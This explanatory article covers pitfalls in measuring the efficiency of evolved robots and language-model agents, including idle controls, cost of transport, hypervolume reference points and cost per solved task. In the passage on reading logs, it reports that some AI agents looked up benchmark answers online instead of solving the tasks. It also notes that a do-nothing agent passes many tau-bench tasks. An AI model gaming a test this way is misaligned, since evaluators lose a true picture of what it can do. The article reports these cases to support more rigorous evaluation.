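The control misses robots that use their muscles without walking. One might push itself over, and another might vibrate across the floor because of a simulator fault. Doubling the test time would expose only the first, because its distance stops growing once it has fallen.

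For language-model agents, the equivalent control is an agent that does nothing. In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests, and the scorer mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state, which for some tasks means unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that such an agent can pass 5 of 115 retail tasks. It costs almost nothing to run, so it would look extremely efficient.

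### Success rates and matched performance

The evaluator next needs to define success, such as travelling 1 metre further than the control, and count the robots and runs that achieve it. It is best to choose the threshold before seeing the energy figures, since a later choice could favour one side. If no robot succeeds, there is no efficiency to report, which is why Corucci and colleagues left S1 out of their energy trend on land.

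If some robots succeed, the evaluator can compare energy use among those that travel about equally far. Zhang made a similar comparison, but the second objective was how well a body moved under a very simple controller without sensors. In each of five pairs of runs, one run selected for task reward alone and the other for both objectives. Zhang took the best task reward from the reward-only run, kept all designs from either run that came within 5% of it, and compared their scores on the second objective.

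The search with two objectives won in three of the five pairs. In the other two, none of its designs came within 5%, and Zhang counted these as losses. Treating them as missing data would have changed the result to three wins out of three. The search missed the target of four wins that Zhang had set in advance.

One of the three wins was also doubtful. The search with two objectives had 11 designs in the comparison and the other had 2. The best of 11 will usually beat the best of 2, even if the designs are equally good on average. When Zhang repeatedly drew equal numbers of designs from each search, the two-objective search won only 48.7% of the time. A matched comparison therefore needs similar numbers of candidates as well as similar performance.

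### Cost of transport

Engineers often combine energy and distance into a single figure, the cost of transport, which *The Simplest Walking Robot* (2023) defines as

cost of transport = energy ÷ (weight × distance)

A lower cost of transport is better, and the units cancel. For example, a 2-kilogram robot weighs about 19.6 newtons. If it uses 98 joules to walk 5 metres, its cost of transport is 98 ÷ (19.6 × 5), or 1.0.

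At zero distance, the formula divides by zero. If the motors are running, its value grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. An idle robot gives 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. If the software replaces that undefined value with zero, the idle robot will rank first.

Sprawling is harder to spot because it produces an ordinary number. If the same robot collapses forwards by 0.01 metres while using 0.02 joules, its cost of transport is about 0.1, a tenth of the walker's, because gravity supplied most of the energy. This is why the checks start with the unactuated control and the success threshold.

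Using the ratio as an objective carries the same risk. *Diversity-based Design Assist for Large Legged Robots* (2020) uses its reciprocal as the fitness score, so a robot that runs its motors without moving forwards scores zero. But the formula would give a very high score to a robot that fell forwards while its motors did almost no work.

Cost of transport also depends on speed. The robot in *The Simplest Walking Robot* used roughly the same power at every speed, so its cost of transport fell when it walked faster. *LEVA* (2025), a study of a cargo vehicle with legs and wheels, found a similar relationship and excluded measurements taken too far below the commanded speed. So even working robots are best compared at similar speeds.

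### Selection differentials

An evaluator with the search's records can also check what selection was acting on by calculating each trait's selection differential. This is the trait's average among the chosen parents, weighted by their number of offspring, minus its average in the whole population before selection. The covariance formula gives the differential's expected value, which for the four motionless robots was −7.1 percentage points for active voxels and zero for distance.

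Dividing each differential by the trait's standard deviation makes objectives with different units comparable. The standard deviation of active voxels among the four robots is 22.4 points, so the standardised differential is about −0.32. If every distance is the same, the standard deviation is zero and the evaluator can record that there was no selection on distance.

A negative differential for energy is normal in a healthy search. It becomes a warning sign when it stays negative for many generations while the differential for distance stays near zero.

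This check can miss the problem in two ways. First, if selection favours robots that sprawl further, the differential for distance will be positive even though none of them walks. Second, once all the robots have lost their muscle, the differential for energy also drops to about zero, so someone who looks only at the last few generations would see no selection for low energy. The program therefore has to record parents from the start.

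### Rerunning the search

A rerun without the energy objective, known as an ablation, tests whether that objective caused the loss of muscle. A second rerun, in which the program picks survivors and parents at random, shows what mutation does without selection. The table gives invented averages for active voxels in the final populations.

| Original search | Without the energy objective | Without any selection | Likely explanation |
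|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 30% | Selection for low energy removed the muscle |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | Selection on another objective removed it |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | Biased mutation could explain the loss |

If the robots start to walk after the energy objective is removed, that objective may have been keeping the search stuck on robots that couldn't walk. The designer would then learn more from the number of runs that produced walkers than from the amount of muscle.

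Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. Lee and colleagues did two runs without a length penalty on wrong answers, and either one alone would have been misleading.

Removing an objective also changes how Pareto selection works, because fewer pairs of candidates are incomparable. Another control could keep the same number of objectives but replace each robot's energy score with a random number. These reruns help explain why the original robots' energy scores are low, but they don't show whether those robots work.

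### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume, the area that a front dominates, is measured from a reference point that the evaluator chooses. For a single robot that is better than the reference point on both objectives, it is

(distance − reference distance) × (reference actuation − actuation)

where actuation is the percentage of active voxels. The table compares two reference points, both at 100% actuation.

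| Robots on the front | Reference distance 0 m | Reference distance −1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Idle robot (0 m, 0% active) | 0 | 100 |
| Walker (1 m, 60% active) | 40 | 80 |
| Both | 40 | 140 |

With the reference at 0 metres, the idle robot adds no area. At −1 metre, it covers an area of 100 by itself, more than the walker's 80. When both robots are present, it adds only 60 to the total because their areas overlap.

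A common way of choosing the reference point can cause a smaller version of this error. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) samples random candidates, finds the worst value of each objective on their non-dominated front, and sets the reference point a tenth of the front's range beyond those values. If random robots on the front travelled between 0 and 0.5 metres, the reference distance would be −0.05. With the actuation reference still at 100%, an idle robot would score 5.

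*Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the same method because poor algorithms can otherwise score zero. This makes sense for telling weak algorithms apart, but a population in which no candidate can walk should score zero.

A distant reference point also favours extreme candidates in general. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) compares two sets of points on objectives to be minimised. One contains the extremes (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other contains (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With the reference point at (11, 11), the extremes have a hypervolume of 96 and the other set has 94. Moving the reference point to (6, 6) changes these values to 11 and 19, so the extremes then score lower.

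*Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026) advises choosing a reference point that reflects the "worst relevant" outcome. For walking robots, the success threshold is a natural choice. If it is 1 metre, robots that stay idle or sprawl a centimetre add nothing to the hypervolume.

Hypervolume can still be hard to interpret. Zhang tried it in an earlier version of the matched comparison but abandoned it because the gap in hypervolume between two searches correlated strongly (+0.83) with the gap in task reward, so it gave little information about the second objective. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, proved more generally that no finite set of scores, each calculated for one front at a time, can always determine whether one front is better than another. A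 plot of the fronts should therefore accompany the hypervolume figure.

### Watching the behaviour

Some failures are obvious on video but pass every numerical check. A robot that vibrates across the floor can beat its unactuated control, travel far and have a low cost of transport. The evaluator should watch robots from every run, including some from the low-energy end of the front and some chosen at random, because the best performers may not be typical.

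The equivalent check for language-model agents is reading their logs. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of them. They found that some agents had searched online for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the tasks. They also found a data leak in one agent program, so they excluded its results.

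In *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language-model judge that relied on the conversation missed 44% of the safety violations found by a system that also checked service logs and final files. Human reviewers who did not know which system had flagged each case confirmed all 12 missed violations.

People inspecting the results can watch only a sample of a large population, and a video of a motionless robot doesn't show whether selection or drift removed its muscle.

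### The bias from comparing only successes

Measuring efficiency only among successful robots can introduce a new bias if different kinds of robots succeed under different conditions. Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. If a treatment keeps very ill patients alive, the average quality of life among survivors may fall even though the treatment made nobody worse off.

Suppose an evaluator tests two robots on ten terrains. Robot P crosses only the two flat ones, with a cost of transport of 0.6. Robot Q crosses the same two at 0.5 and also crosses six rough ones at 1.0. Q's average over the eight terrains it crosses is 0.875, so P looks more efficient, although Q uses less energy on both terrains that P can cross.

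Here the evaluator can compare the robots on the two terrains they both crossed. Separate evolutionary runs with different materials rarely allow such a direct comparison. Matching robots by distance doesn't fully solve the problem, because distance is also an outcome of the search. For example, robots made of one material may reach 5 metres in nearly every run, while those made of another do so only in the luckiest runs.

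It is best to report the success rate together with the efficiency of the successes. P crossed 2 of 10 terrains at an average cost of 0.6, and Q crossed 8 of 10 at 0.875. Comparing the average costs is still biased, but the success rates show that the robots succeeded on very different sets of terrains. For S1 on land, the success rate would be zero and the efficiency would be undefined.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) takes a similar approach to evaluating methods for choosing software agents on a budget. One of its scores leaves out cases in which a method makes no recommendation. The paper therefore also reports a score that counts those cases as failures, so a method cannot look good by recommending an agent only when the choice is easy.

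### Cost per solved task

Evaluations of language models have started to combine cost and success in one figure. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of a correct answer as

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt ÷ probability of success

If each attempt costs $0.10 and independently succeeds 20% of the time, a correct answer costs $0.50 on average. This average is called the cost-of-pass, and it is infinite for a model that never succeeds, however cheap its attempts are.

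Ye and colleagues use a stricter version for agents. They run each task three times and divide the total cost by the number of tasks the agent solves in all three runs. The table shows four of the models they tested on 161 general tasks.

| Model | Cost per run | Tasks solved in all three runs | Cost per task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 48.4% | $0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.51 | 55.9% | $2.74 |
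| GPT 5.4 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |

The joint measure reverses the order of the last three models. Of these three, Claude Opus 4.6 costs the most per run but the least per solved task. The differences are so small that, by our arithmetic from the rounded costs, solving one more task would put GPT 5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash is by far the cheapest on both measures, although it solves fewer than half the tasks.

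A ratio of averages can also hide a loss of ability. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the run that did not collapse ended at about 2,670 tokens per correct answer, while the least accurate of the collapsed runs used about 990. All four collapsed runs did better on this ratio than the stable one. They could still solve many of the easier problems with few tokens, but the ratio does not show which problems they could no longer solve.

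Erol and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating the cost separately for each question. If a model cannot solve a question, or would cost more than a human expert, they use the expert's estimated cost instead. Each question the model fails then adds to the average cost by an amount that depends on the expert's fee.

Joint measures are also only as reliable as the accuracy and cost figures used to calculate them. In Srinivasan and Menzies' main comparison, the leading software agent cost $170.78 to run on 48 tasks. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. They also compared each agent on the accuracy–cost fronts of seven benchmarks with the next more expensive agent on the same front. In 27 of the 35 comparisons, the more expensive agent was not significantly more accurate.

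One run had a published cost of $489.29, although its token records implied $41.76, because of how the published figure accounted for cached prompts. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) warns that such errors are easy to miss, because a program that counts a call twice still produces a plausible dollar figure. Evaluators can catch them by recalculating a few costs from the raw logs.
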